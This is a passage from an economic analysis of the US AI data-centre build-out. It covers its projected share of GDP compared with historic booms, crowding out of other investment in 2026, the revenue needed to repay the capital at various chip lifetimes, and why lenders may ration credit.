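Official statistics may miss some of the equipment. According to ING, American imports of technology products have tripled in two years to $60 billion a month, or about 2.3% of GDP, compared with Juniewicz's figure of 1.5% for all computing infrastructure. The two figures need not match, since some imports are household goods, some are components and some are re-exported. But Carpinelli and colleagues note that statisticians may also misclassify AI servers as inputs used up in production, which would understate investment.

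### How the projection reaches 3.6%

Van Nieuwerburgh's March calculation starts with a data centre that draws 200 megawatts. The building costs $2.2 billion, power connections $0.4 billion and computing equipment $5.6 billion, for a total of $8.2 billion. Announced and planned projects could add as much as 200 gigawatts in the United States between 2026 and 2032. That equals a thousand such sites, at a total cost of $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years in which GDP grows 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, the cost averages 2.8% of GDP.

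The calculation assumes that developers will build everything they have planned on schedule, so it is too high if they cancel or delay projects. Many of the chips installed in 2026 will also need replacing before 2032, and the calculation leaves out that cost, which makes it too low.

The September version assumes 183 GW of new capacity, slightly less than the March version. About 57 GW is already installed. Mint's *The AI build-out is becoming the biggest economic bet in US history* puts the total cost of the new capacity at $10.3 trillion, which works out to about $56 billion per gigawatt. That is up from $41 billion in March and well above Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion for the up-front cost of a site. This higher cost per gigawatt explains the rise in the projected share of GDP.

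Spending started well below the 3.6% average, so its share of GDP would have to rise above that average later. If investment came to about $400 billion in 2025 and $750 billion in 2026, reaching a total of $10.3 trillion would take about $1.5 trillion a year from 2027 to 2032, or 4% of GDP.

Keeping the build-out to a few percent of GDP requires spending to grow much more slowly than in recent years. CBS News reports a forecast from the consultancy Capital Economics that hyperscaler spending will double to around $800 billion in 2026, then rise 25% to $1 trillion in 2027. If spending kept growing 25% a year while GDP grew 5%, its share of GDP would take about four years to rise from 2% to 4%. If spending doubled every year, the share would pass 4% in just over a year and 17%, roughly the share of all US private fixed investment, in a little over three. No published projection shows spending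 doubling every year.

### Past booms and programmes

Dollar comparisons between projects more than a century apart are of little use. IPM's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history* (2026) puts the cost of America's nineteenth-century railroads at about $173 billion in today's money, which would make the AI build-out almost sixty times as large. If each is measured as a share of the economy of its time, the AI build-out would be less than twice as large.

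Even these shares depend on the dates chosen. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft gives an average of 2.4% of GDP for US railroads between 1865 and 1890. His September figure is 2.24% for 1870 to 1890, according to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*. Between the two versions, his estimate for the interstate highways fell from 1.6% to a little over 1%, and his estimate for telecoms rose from 0.8% to a little over 1%.

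Twenty-year averages also hide the peaks. British railway investment reached roughly 7% of national output in 1847, at the height of the railway mania. American housing investment was between 6 and 7% of GDP in 2005, about two percentage points above its usual level. The evidence for early American railroads is weaker. A College of William & Mary working paper, quoted by tripletao in an online discussion, gives 2.93% of GDP for the 1850s and 4.31% for 1848 to 1854, although the second figure may include the effects of earlier investment.

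Neither the Manhattan Project nor the Apollo programme reached 1% of US GDP in any single year, although forecasters often use 1% as a ceiling because they believe that one of them did. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts the peak of the Manhattan Project at 0.4% of GDP and the peak of NASA's whole budget during Apollo at 0.8%. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, close to 1% of one year's GDP at the time (about $220 billion), but the government spent it over about four years. NASA's spending peaked at about $5.9 billion in 1966, or roughly 0.75% of GDP, and Apollo was only part of that.

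Carey and Cotra applied the 1% figure to a single training run. A run is a one-off cost, as the Manhattan Project was, so comparing their total costs is defensible. But neither programme supports 1% as a limit on what an industry can spend every year.

| Investment | Average share of GDP per year | Peak |
|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1840s | – | about 7% (1847) |
| US railroads, 1865–1890 or 1870–1890 | 2.2–2.4% | – |
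| US electrification, 1905–1925 | 1.1% | – |
| US interstate highways, from 1956 | 1–1.6% | – |
| US telecoms, from the mid-1990s | 0.8–1% | – |
| US housing, 2000s | – | 6–7% (2005) |
| Manhattan Project | about 0.2% | 0.4% |
| NASA during Apollo | – | 0.8% |
| US data centres, 2025–2032 (projected) | 3.6% | above 4% |

The projected build-out would average a larger share of GDP than any earlier infrastructure programme in the table, but its peak could still be lower than those of British railways or American housing. The claim that AI would be the largest investment boom in American history is therefore true only if the comparison is limited to new infrastructure networks.

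AI investment stands out more for how fast it is rising, and a faster rise brings higher adjustment costs. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, calculates that it is rising by 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year, compared with about 0.5 at the fastest point of the housing boom and 0.15 in the telecoms boom (Asianet Newsable, *AI Boom Is Triggering 'Dutch Disease' In The US Economy*). Vanguard's estimate is smaller, a cumulative rise of about 1.1 percentage points between three and four years into the cycle, but it still shows a generally steeper path than in the four earlier booms Vanguard examined.

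### What precedent can prove

Britain once spent 7% of its output on building railways, and its economy kept functioning even though many investors lost money, so 3.6% is possible for a much richer country. Britain might have managed more than 7%, since railway investment usually fell because the network was largely complete or investors had lost confidence, rather than because the economy had reached its limit.

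The United States devoted more than a third of its output to the military at the height of the Second World War, using rationing, price controls, conscription and bans on some civilian production. No private company has those powers, so the ceiling for a privately financed build-out is much lower than for a country that mobilizes for AI as it would for a war.

Railways also leave more behind for the same share of GDP. Track laid in 1847 could carry trains for decades, while chips may need replacing after about five years. In Van Nieuwerburgh's March calculation, computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a site. If spending on sites ran at 3.6% of GDP a year, about 2.4% of GDP would go on equipment. With a five-year life, the stock of equipment could never be worth more than about 12% of GDP at purchase prices, and keeping it at that level would take the same 2.4% every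 year. Carpinelli and colleagues similarly argue that a permanent rise in demand for compute requires sustained, rapid replacement. If data-centre spending stopped, most of the computing capacity would be obsolete within a few years.

### Why a rising share becomes harder to sustain

An economy can only invest what someone saves:

investment = national saving + net borrowing from abroad

If AI investment rose from 1% to 4% of GDP, other investment would have to fall by three percentage points of GDP unless Americans saved more or foreigners lent more. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* reports an estimate that hyperscaler capex of $1.09 trillion in 2027 would equal about 19% of US private fixed investment, which implies that private fixed investment is about 17% of GDP. Losing three points would therefore cut non-AI investment by nearly a fifth.

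Much of this adjustment happens through interest rates. In *AI Versus Everything Else*, Krugman describes how a surge in borrowing pushes up rates when the economy is close to full employment, so other borrowers drop their plans. Economists call this crowding out and usually discuss it when talking about government deficits. It need not happen in a slump, when workers and savings are idle, and the extra spending may even encourage other businesses to invest.

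Higher rates affect data centres less than houses because chips wear out so quickly. The yearly cost of owning an asset is roughly

yearly cost = price × (interest rate + yearly loss of value)

When the interest rate rises from 5% to 6%, the annual cost of owning a chip that loses 25% of its value a year rises from 30% of its price to 31%, an increase of about 3%. For a house that loses 2% a year, the annual cost rises from 7% to 8%, an increase of 14%. The same rise in interest rates therefore discourages homebuilders much more than chip buyers.

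Competition between AI companies weakens the effect of prices further. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models companies that compete for a few dominant positions. In the model, each company invests to gain a lead over the others, and together they invest about 1.5 times as much as would be best for society. Companies in such a race can keep spending even when the resources would be worth more elsewhere.

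The build-out also competes with other industries for labour and materials. Electricians wiring a data centre cannot wire apartments, and memory chips used in servers are unavailable to carmakers. Wages and prices rise until some buyers drop out. These increases also make the AI build-out more expensive, so the same share of GDP buys fewer chips and buildings.

The build-out's share of GDP stops rising when the expected return on the next data centre no longer covers the rising cost of money, labour and equipment. It could stop at 3% if customers pay little for AI, or go well above 7% if they pay a great deal.

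### Crowding out in 2026

According to an analysis of Census Bureau data reported by IPM, the value of new data-centre construction more than doubled in two years to $85 billion annually, while all other construction fell by 8%. The increase for data centres was $48 billion, while construction of new houses and apartments fell by $29 billion.

Business investment follows a similar pattern. *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reports an analyst's finding that the decline outside AI was broad-based. ING finds that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six consecutive quarters, from the end of 2024 to the beginning of 2026.

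Other investment fell while AI investment rose, but these figures do not show how much of the fall AI caused. ING attributes weak homebuilding to high mortgage rates and the rise in house prices after the pandemic. It attributes the fall in other technology construction to the end of a federal subsidy programme for chip factories. AI may have contributed to the high mortgage rates, but it did not cause the earlier rise in house prices or the end of the subsidies.

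Commentators disagree about how much AI has raised interest rates. Krugman considers it the main cause of the rise in long-term rates. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* describes a general view that AI accounts for most of the roughly one-point increase in the ten-year Treasury yield over the past year. The article questions this view and suggests that the yield may have risen because investors expect the Federal Reserve to keep its own rate higher. If so, interest rates would have squeezed housing even without an AI boom, although AI could still be contributing to the inflation that the Federal Reserve is responding to.

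The same article gives stronger evidence for competition over physical resources. Businesses in different parts of the country report that they cannot find construction workers, partly because the government has deported many of them. Prices of computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026, after falling for decades before the boom. This increase is hard to explain without demand from data centres, and it brings no offsetting gain to chip buyers outside AI.

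Total investment also rose, at an annual rate of 12.7% in that quarter, so AI spending did not replace other investment dollar for dollar. Krugman argues that foreign capital financed the technology boom of the 1990s, which let other investment grow at the same time, and that no such inflow is visible now. But the National Memo reports that the trade deficit rose to near-record levels in the third quarter, largely because of imported chips. A country with a larger trade deficit has to borrow more from abroad or sell more assets to foreigners. Foreign savings were therefore probably paying for more of the boom than Krugman allowed, although one quarter of data is too little to settle the matter.

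*What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) models this foreign supply of capital as unlimited. According to Windfall Trust's account, the return investors require in the model does not depend on how much AI companies invest, so AI can expand without raising the cost of capital for anyone else. This extreme case is useful but less realistic for the United States, which borrows enough to affect interest rates worldwide. The model also leaves out shortages of electricians and chips, which foreign savings cannot relieve quickly.

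Without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, which would have helped other sectors grow. Furman estimates, in what he calls very rough terms, that this growth might have made up about half of what AI contributed. If so, crowding out is large, but the build-out still adds to total output.

Forecasters disagree about whether higher interest rates will eventually slow AI as well. Slok argues that higher rates have done little to restrain it and that only more power, chips and infrastructure can relieve the pressure. The Business Times' *Wall Street sees US growth slowing in 2027 as AI boom fades* reports that economists at Morgan Stanley say AI investment is sensitive to rates. The cost formula supports Slok on chips. Morgan Stanley's view is more plausible for the buildings, which last longer, and for companies that depend on lenders or a high share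 price. Most economists in the same article expected the Federal Reserve to raise rates two or three times within four months, which would test both views.

So far, other borrowers and buyers have borne most of the cost. Evidence from 2026 shows that the build-out, at about 1 to 2% of GDP, is already large enough to displace other investment, but it does not show a share at which AI spending itself would have to stop. Voters may object before lenders do. CBS News reports that investors expected the 2026 midterm election results to make data centres slower and more expensive to build.

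### A government project on the scale of Manhattan or Apollo

In July 2025 Berg and Ho estimated how large a training run the United States could carry out if the government combined private AI resources and spent the same share of GDP as at the peak of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme. The Manhattan Project's 0.4% would be $122 billion a year, and the 0.8% that NASA received during Apollo would be $244 billion. They concluded that the run could reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

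Their first calculation spends $244 billion a year for three years, with four fifths going to hardware. An H100 chip provides 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second per dollar at 16-bit precision. They assume that this improves by 30% a year and doubles if developers train at 8-bit precision. The chips run for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed:

0.8 × $244 billion × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 0.4 × 8.64 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

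A second calculation extrapolates Nvidia's sales growth and assumes that the project takes over nearly all the American hardware. This gives 27 million H100-equivalents and a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. At 40% of the H100's 8-bit speed, the same chips would produce about 1.8 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to the headline estimate. Berg and Ho thought electricity would not stop the project, because the 7.4 GW it needed was less than the new gas-fired capacity already planned for 2027, and the government could use emergency powers to give it priority.

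The estimate assumes ample political support and investment. It leaves out the time developers need to test their methods at intermediate sizes, which Berg and Ho give as a reason for doubt. They also say the extra demand could raise chip prices. If price-performance stayed constant over the three years instead of improving by 30% annually, the first calculation would give 0.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, a quarter less.

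Private companies have since reached the budget without a government project. Juniewicz estimates that US spending on AI infrastructure was 0.8% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, the same share as NASA at its peak. No training run has come near the estimated size, because the chips are spread across many companies, which use most of them for other work. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need 400 times the compute of Grok 4, the largest known run. If the largest run grew 5x a year, it would use about 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP at the end of 2027, an eighth of the estimate, and would reach the full size about 15 months later.

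A national project's advantage would therefore come mostly from concentrating chips that companies already own or have ordered. If chipmakers sold 2.5 times as many H100-equivalents in 2026 as in 2025, the world total would rise from 20 million to more than 50 million by the end of the year. The project's 27 million would be about half of that. Taking them for 100 days would leave their owners with far less capacity to serve customers, so the government would have to pay the companies for lost revenue as well as for the hardware.

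## Whether revenue can repay the investment

Investors will keep paying for data centres only while they expect customers to repay them. A site's revenue has to cover its running costs, and what is left has to return the capital with a profit before the equipment loses its value. For a site that earns the same amount every year, the condition is

yearly revenue = yearly running costs + capital × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

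Here r is the return investors require and n is the useful life in years. The last term works like a fixed mortgage payment because n payments of that size repay the capital and pay interest at rate r on the outstanding balance.

Suppose $1 trillion of capital must earn a 10% return and running costs take 40% of revenue. The remaining 60% must then repay the capital and provide the return. If the equipment lasts five years, this requires $264 billion a year, so annual revenue must be 264 ÷ 0.6, or about $440 billion. If the equipment lasts only three years, the capital cost rises to $402 billion a year and the required revenue to about $670 billion.

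| Useful life | Yearly capital cost at 10% | Revenue needed at 10% | Revenue needed at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $402 billion | $670 billion | $730 billion |
| 4 years | $315 billion | $526 billion | $584 billion |
| 5 years | $264 billion | $440 billion | $497 billion |
| 6 years | $230 billion | $383 billion | $440 billion |

Cutting the hardware's useful life from five years to three raises the required revenue by about half. Raising the required return from 10% to 15% adds only 13% at a five-year life.

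The condition applies to money that a company has not yet spent. Once it has paid for a data centre, it will keep operating it as long as revenue covers the running costs, even if investors never get their capital back. In the five-year example, $176 billion a year would be enough. If revenue were disappointing, companies would therefore stop buying new chips long before they switched off old ones.

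### How long chips stay useful

A chip's owner will retire it while it still works if it earns less than its electricity and space cost, or if a newer chip could earn more from the same power supply. The dispute over useful life is therefore mostly about future prices for computation. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI equipment lasts four years. Van Nieuwerburgh uses six years in his latest calculation and tests three as an alternative.

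One reason to assume a short life for equipment is that hardware keeps improving. If each new generation offers 30% more computation per dollar every year, the computation from an old chip should sell for about 23% less each year. If revenue in the five-year example falls at that rate and running costs stay at 40% of revenue, the equipment has to earn about $660 billion in its first year, falling to $230 billion in its fifth. The first-year figure is almost as high as the amount that equipment with a steady income would have to earn each year if it lasted only three years. Faster hardware progress therefore benefits people who rent computation at the expense of those who already own chips.

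Chip rents rose in the spring of 2026, which supports assuming a longer useful life for chips, since owners could earn more from older ones. Van Nieuwerburgh also notes that if the supply of new hardware falls short, existing sites become more valuable because they face less competition. But he warns that prices during a shortage do not show what prices will be once the projects now under construction open. If builders keep to their plans, a chip installed in 2026 will compete with far more capacity in 2029 than exists today.

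Buildings can become obsolete too. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that a rack of ordinary servers often drew 5 to 10 kilowatts, that current AI racks can draw well above 100, and that many older data centres cannot house AI racks without extensive rebuilding. Sites designed for today's racks may have the same problem in ten years.

### What the published estimates require

Van Nieuwerburgh applies the return condition to all the capacity he expects in the United States by 2032. In September 2026 he concluded that the AI industry would need about $3.7 trillion of annual revenue by 2032, according to CNA. That estimate assumes $10.3 trillion of investment, which covers the 183 GW that developers would finish by 2032 and work on another 118 GW that they would finish later. Dividing $10.3 trillion by 183 GW therefore overstates the cost of a gigawatt, which he still puts at $41 billion. His total rose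 after March because of the later projects, not because sites became more expensive.

An October revision leaves out those later projects. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports that the revision covers nearly $9 trillion of investment and 188 GW of added capacity, and lowers the required revenue to $3.55 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh assumes a 10% return before any borrowing, a six-year life for computing equipment, and running costs equal to half of revenue. The sites must earn the required revenue once they are fully operating, but he does not predict that sales will reach that level in 2032.

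The formula roughly reproduces his result. About two thirds of the money, or $6.1 trillion, goes on computing equipment. Repaying that over six years at 10% costs $1.4 trillion a year. If the buildings and power connections last 20 years, repaying the other $2.9 trillion adds $0.3 trillion a year. Doubling the total to allow for running costs gives about $3.5 trillion a year.

His alternative assumptions raise the required revenue substantially, to $5.7 trillion if equipment lasts three years or $5.38 trillion if running costs take two thirds of revenue instead of half. By the same formula, cutting the life of the buildings from 20 years to ten adds only about $260 billion.

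The consultancy Bain & Company instead uses the rule of thumb that capex at cloud providers is usually about a quarter of revenue, according to ITPro's *Here's how AI could pay for itself*. Bain expects annual spending on AI infrastructure to reach $1.5 trillion by 2031, which would require $6 trillion of annual revenue at that ratio. In 2025, it used what it called sustainable ratios of capex to revenue, according to a passage reproduced by SemiWiki. It then expected capex of just over $500 billion a year by 2030, which called for $2 trillion of annual revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*. The revenue requirement tripled in a year because Bain's spending forecast roughly tripled.

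Bain's multiple of four is high. If an industry spends the same amount every year on equipment that lasts five years, and running costs take 40% of revenue, it needs revenue of only 2.2 times annual capex to earn a 10% return. It would need four times capex if running costs took about two thirds of revenue. The required multiple is lower while capex is growing, because most of the equipment in use was bought in earlier years, when companies were spending less.

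In late 2025 the bank JPMorgan calculated a much lower figure: the investment it expected through 2030 would need about $650 billion of annual revenue in perpetuity to return 10%. If the payments never end, the capital term in the formula shrinks to capital × r. Fortune (2026) reports that JPMorgan put worldwide AI capex through 2030 at $5.1 trillion before raising the estimate to $5.5 trillion in June. Ten per cent of $5.1 trillion is $510 billion, which leaves $140 billion a year for all running costs and nothing to replace old chips. Repaying all of that capital over five years, with running costs at 40% of revenue, would require about $2.2 trillion of revenue a year. The $650 billion makes sense only as income after owners have paid for replacements.

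Some estimates give the total revenue needed over the life of the equipment. In *AI's $1.5T Question*, the investor dcahn doubles Nvidia's projected yearly data-centre revenue to include everything else in a data centre, then doubles it again to allow for a 50% margin. By this estimate, customers must eventually pay $1.5 trillion to cover a single year's capex, or $300 billion a year over five years. The method doesn't account for how long investors wait to be repaid. At a 10% return, the same capex would need almost $400 billion a year.

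Forecasts of AI spending are not independent evidence that customers will pay. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* projects $765 billion of AI capex in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031, close to Bain's figure, but it derives these numbers from Wall Street's expectations for Nvidia's sales and does not forecast demand for AI. Even estimates of current spending differ widely. ITPro cites $497 billion for 2026 from the research firm IDC and more than $1 trillion from Gartner, which counts a wider range of equipment.

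### How far current revenue is from the target

In September, Van Nieuwerburgh put the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion a year and calculated that it would have to grow roughly 80% annually to reach $3.7 trillion by 2032. Press reports now suggest a higher starting point. Reuters put Anthropic's revenue run rate above $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, 2026), and Axios put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue near $70 billion in late September (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, 2026). Both rely on unnamed sources. The OpenAI figure is especially uncertain because a mid-August report had put the company's run rate at just over $40 billion.

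Together, the two reports imply revenue of about $135 billion a year. The table shows how fast that would have to grow for OpenAI and Anthropic to supply all the required revenue by the date given.

| Estimate | Revenue needed per year | Investment covered | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, September 2026 (CNA) | $3.7 trillion by 2032 | US build-out | 74% |
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 (EconoTimes) | $3.55 trillion, taken as 2032 | US build-out | 72% |
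| The same, with equipment lasting three years | $5.7 trillion | US build-out | 87% |
| Bain, 2025 (Tom's Hardware) | $2 trillion by 2030 | Worldwide | 96% |
| Bain, 2026 (ITPro) | $6 trillion by 2031 | Worldwide | 114% |
| JPMorgan, 2025 | $650 billion, taken as 2030 | Worldwide | 48% |

Growth of 72% a year would be slower than these companies' recent growth. Sherwood News reported in *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) that OpenAI's run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, so if the latest figure is right, it has more than tripled since then. But the companies would have to sustain 72% growth for six years from a much larger base.

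The table also assigns OpenAI and Anthropic more than their share of the cost, because they accounted for less than a third of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest serves companies such as Meta and Google, which can earn money from AI through advertising and cloud services without reporting it as AI revenue. If the two laboratories had to supply a quarter of the $3.55 trillion, their revenue would need to grow by 37% a year.

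Revenue per gigawatt is a better test because it removes the growth that comes from building more capacity. Revenue of $3.55 trillion from 188 GW is about $19 billion a year per gigawatt. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW and a revenue run rate of just over $20 billion, or about $11 billion per gigawatt, so each gigawatt would have to earn a little under twice as much. OpenAI also used part of that power for research, which brings in no immediate revenue, so the capacity that served customers earned more than $11 billion per gigawatt.

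Ordinary subscriptions are unlikely to close the gap. PIMCO, an investment firm, calculates that 4.9 billion users, more than half the world's population, each paying $20 a month would bring in about $1.2 trillion a year. To reach $3.55 trillion, each would have to pay about $60 a month. PIMCO concludes that the industry is either counting on that many users or expecting much of the demand to come from software agents and business programs.

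Bain reaches a similar conclusion from its list of possible revenue sources. It expects consumer products to bring in $200 billion to $400 billion by 2031, and sales to businesses $1 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Even at the top of both ranges, that leaves $4.2 trillion of the $6 trillion. According to ITPro, Bain thinks that up to $200 billion could come from search and advertising, $400 billion from self-driving vehicles, drones and logistics, and $900 billion from robotics and simulation. The remaining $2.7 trillion, which is the largest item and the one with the least evidence behind it, would have to come from developing new products, such as drugs and materials.

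Business Standard's *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres* reports Bain's view that paying for the build-out sustainably would require about one percentage point of extra world GDP growth every year. One per cent of world output is roughly $1.2 trillion, so five years of such growth would add about $6 trillion, the required revenue. Without that growth, the money would have to come from customers' other spending. Bain's 2025 estimate already relied heavily on such shifts. OODA Loop reports that the estimate showed an $800 billion shortfall even if American companies moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested their AI savings in data centres.

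### Counting the same dollar twice

Adding up the AI revenue that companies report can make the industry look closer to its target than it is. Suppose a customer pays Anthropic $100, Anthropic pays Amazon $60 of that for compute, and Amazon spends $30 of the $60 on chips from Nvidia. Together the three companies report $190 of revenue, but only $100 came from the end customer.

Catalyst's *Follow the Money* traces funds through the AI industry from their original sources, which include venture capital, corporate bonds and private credit as well as sales of AI products. When a laboratory uses venture capital to rent chips, the cloud provider records revenue, but the laboratory's investors have not yet earned anything back. A test of whether AI pays for itself should therefore count only what end customers spend.

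Required revenue and actual revenue must be measured at the same point in the chain of payments. In the earlier example, the data centre's owner must receive $440 billion. If the laboratory renting the site spends 60% of its own revenue on that rent and needs the rest for salaries, research and sales, its customers must pay about $730 billion.

### Inferring expectations from the investment itself

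Wachter and Wachter assume that companies invest only when they expect at least to break even. From this they work out how productive AI must become for the spending to make sense, rather than how much revenue would justify it. Economists call this a revealed-preference argument.

In their model, the output of the AI sector depends on its capital K and its productivity z:

output = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

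Each additional dollar of capital adds less output than the one before. Companies keep investing until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the required return and the yearly loss of value. In the model these are 15% and 25%, so the last dollar has to earn 40 cents a year. Solving this condition for K shows that the most profitable capital stock is proportional to productivity, z, so companies want twice as much capital if productivity doubles.

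To estimate how much capital the five hyperscalers wanted before the boom, Wachter and Wachter assume that their $155 billion of capex in 2022 only replaced equipment that had lost its value. If a quarter of the stock loses its value each year, the stock was worth 155 ÷ 0.25, or $620 billion. The estimate of how much capital they want now uses actual and forecast spending for 2024 to 2027, which totals $2,452 billion.

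Call the rise in productivity m. In the first year, companies replace a quarter of the old stock and expand it to m times its former size. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger stock. Therefore

2,452 = 620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25 × m)

which gives m ≈ 2.7. Once companies have finished adjusting their capital, the sector's output also rises 2.7-fold, from about $870 billion a year to $2.3 trillion. The required return drops out of the calculation because it is the same before and after the boom.

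The result does not depend much on how long equipment lasts, since it is 3.0 with a three-year life and 2.3 with a six-year life. It depends somewhat on the $1,090 billion that Wachter and Wachter tentatively assume for 2027, for which no company has issued formal guidance. If spending in 2027 only matched 2026, m would be about 2.4. The starting point matters more, because the $155 billion includes Amazon's warehouses and other non-AI assets. If half of it were unrelated to AI and stayed constant, m would be about 4.4.

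Calculating m separately for each company gives 2.0 for Amazon, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Oracle started from a much smaller base than Amazon, so it needs a larger AI success relative to its old business.

These figures measure what managers believe. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that managers may all make the same mistake, as they did in the late 1990s when they built far more fibre-optic cable than customers wanted. Companies racing for a few dominant positions may also overinvest together, even if each plan looks sensible on its own. Cautious managers, or a monopolist that restricts supply to keep prices high, would instead invest less than the expected productivity justifies.

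### What follows if investors are wrong

If productivity rises by less than 2.7 times, some of the investment will lose money. In that case, Wachter and Wachter expect share prices to fall and some borrowers to miss interest payments or go bankrupt. Companies would then let their capital shrink, which would reverse part of the growth from AI. If the gains never arrive, they write, the build-out would be the largest misallocation of capital in history. *Financing the AI boom* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, concludes that the boom can last only if AI companies meet high earnings expectations.

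American railways are often given as an example of overbuilding that turned out well. The network peaked at 254,000 miles in 1916 and had shrunk to about 93,000 by 2020, but most of the abandonment came decades after the construction boom, when cars and highways had taken over. AI investors cannot wait decades for revenue, because customers who arrive in ten years will be paying to use newer machines.

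Investors could also be right about AI and still stop increasing their spending. After a single 2.7-fold rise in productivity, the companies in the model eventually need only $441 billion of capex a year to maintain their capital, about 60% less than the 2027 estimate. A second rise of the same size would support almost $1.2 trillion a year, and a third would support $3.2 trillion. A company that expects spending to keep growing into the 2030s is therefore betting on further breakthroughs of the same size.

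### The value of the work and who keeps it

People who expect AI to pay for itself usually point to the size of the wage bill. If labour receives two thirds of output, as the Wachters' model implies, pay for all work in the United States comes to about $21 trillion a year. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of $3.55 trillion is 17% of that. American data centres also sell to the rest of the world.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a future "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of AI systems working much faster than people. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million additional workers who each produce $175,000 a year, for a total of $52 trillion, more than the output of the United States. A small fraction of that would repay any data centre now planned. But in their model, reaching $52 trillion would take about three further 2.7-fold rises in productivity, one more than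 their most optimistic scenario includes.

Other economists expect far less. Wachter and Wachter cite an estimate by Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7% over ten years. At the current size of the US economy, that is worth roughly $220 billion a year, before counting the effect of any extra investment. If he is right, AI companies could keep the whole gain and still not earn $3.55 trillion from American customers, unless they took most of it from existing businesses. Otherwise, they would have to earn most of it abroad. Economists therefore disagree about returns largely because they disagree about how much work AI will be able to do.

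Companies also cannot charge the full value of that work. If an AI system does a job worth $1 for 30 cents, the customer keeps the other 70 cents. At that price, earning $3.55 trillion would mean doing work worth nearly $12 trillion, more than half of the American wage bill.

Competition can push the price down further, towards the cost of computation. Korinek and McKelvey use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by two thirds a year. If that is right and prices fall equally fast, a company has to sell three times as much work each year to keep its revenue constant, and about five times as much to increase it by 72% a year. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens has recently grown even faster than fivefold a year, but a fivefold rise every year for six years would multiply the amount of work more than 15,000-fold.

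Prices need not fall that fast for the newest models. Customers can spend the savings on more capable systems, and a laboratory with a clear lead can charge more than its costs. But the lead has to last long enough for the laboratory to recover the cost of its hardware, and each competitor's new data centre makes that less likely. Some AI revenue also replaces money the same company was already earning. When Google shows an advertisement in a chatbot instead of on a search page, only the difference in income helps repay its new chips.

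### The danger of buying a year too early

Amodei expects industry-wide spending on infrastructure to reach "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029", according to Wachter and Wachter. He also puts the cost of a gigawatt at $10 billion to $15 billion, about a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's $41 billion. The two figures are consistent if Amodei means the cost per year. Repaying $41 billion at 10%, with equipment that lasts three to five years and buildings that last 20, costs $9 billion to $13 billion a year, and running the site adds about $1 billion. In that case, his trillions are probably what companies will pay each year to use compute, not capex.

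He is confident about the industry, but not about every company in it. He would rather lose customers than overestimate demand, because a company that overestimates could run out of cash. Suppose a laboratory with $100 billion of revenue expects to reach $300 billion next year and signs contracts for $180 billion of compute that year. If revenue only doubles, the laboratory has $20 billion left for everything else. If the growth comes a year late, it owes $80 billion more than it earns, before any other expenses, and could run out of cash before the growth arrives.

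Buying early is expensive even for an owner that can afford to wait. If $1 trillion of equipment stands idle for the first of its five years, it has to bring in about $580 billion a year over the remaining four, instead of $440 billion a year over all five. A hyperscaler can cover part of that loss from its other businesses or rent the chips to someone else. A laboratory with long-term contracts and few other sources of income would find the loss much harder to absorb.

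Buying too little compute is also risky, because customers may move to a competitor and not come back. But a laboratory that does so can usually still pay its bills, and it can rent extra capacity at short notice, as Anthropic did in 2026, although at a higher price. A cautious laboratory will therefore commit to less compute than its own demand forecast would justify. The gap will be widest when revenue is growing fastest, because a one-year error in timing then costs the most.

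## Where the capital can come from

Lenders may refuse to fund a data centre that would eventually repay its cost, because they earn only interest if AI succeeds but can lose most of the loan if it fails. They therefore care more about the chance of failure than about the size of the possible profits.

### Why lenders may refuse a profitable project

Suppose a lender wants to earn 5% on average over a year and thinks that the borrower has a 20% chance of failing. If that happens, the lender can sell the borrower's chips for 40% of the loan. The interest rate i then has to satisfy

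0.8 × (1 + i) + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.05

which gives about 21%. The borrower knows its customers better and may put the chance of failure at 5%, which would make 8% a fair rate. If the project returns 15%, the borrower can afford 8% but not 21%, so the project goes unfunded even if the borrower is right. It cannot settle the argument by showing its accounts, because most of the revenue lies in future years. Charging more also has limits, since a higher interest bill makes failure more likely. Economists call the result credit rationing.

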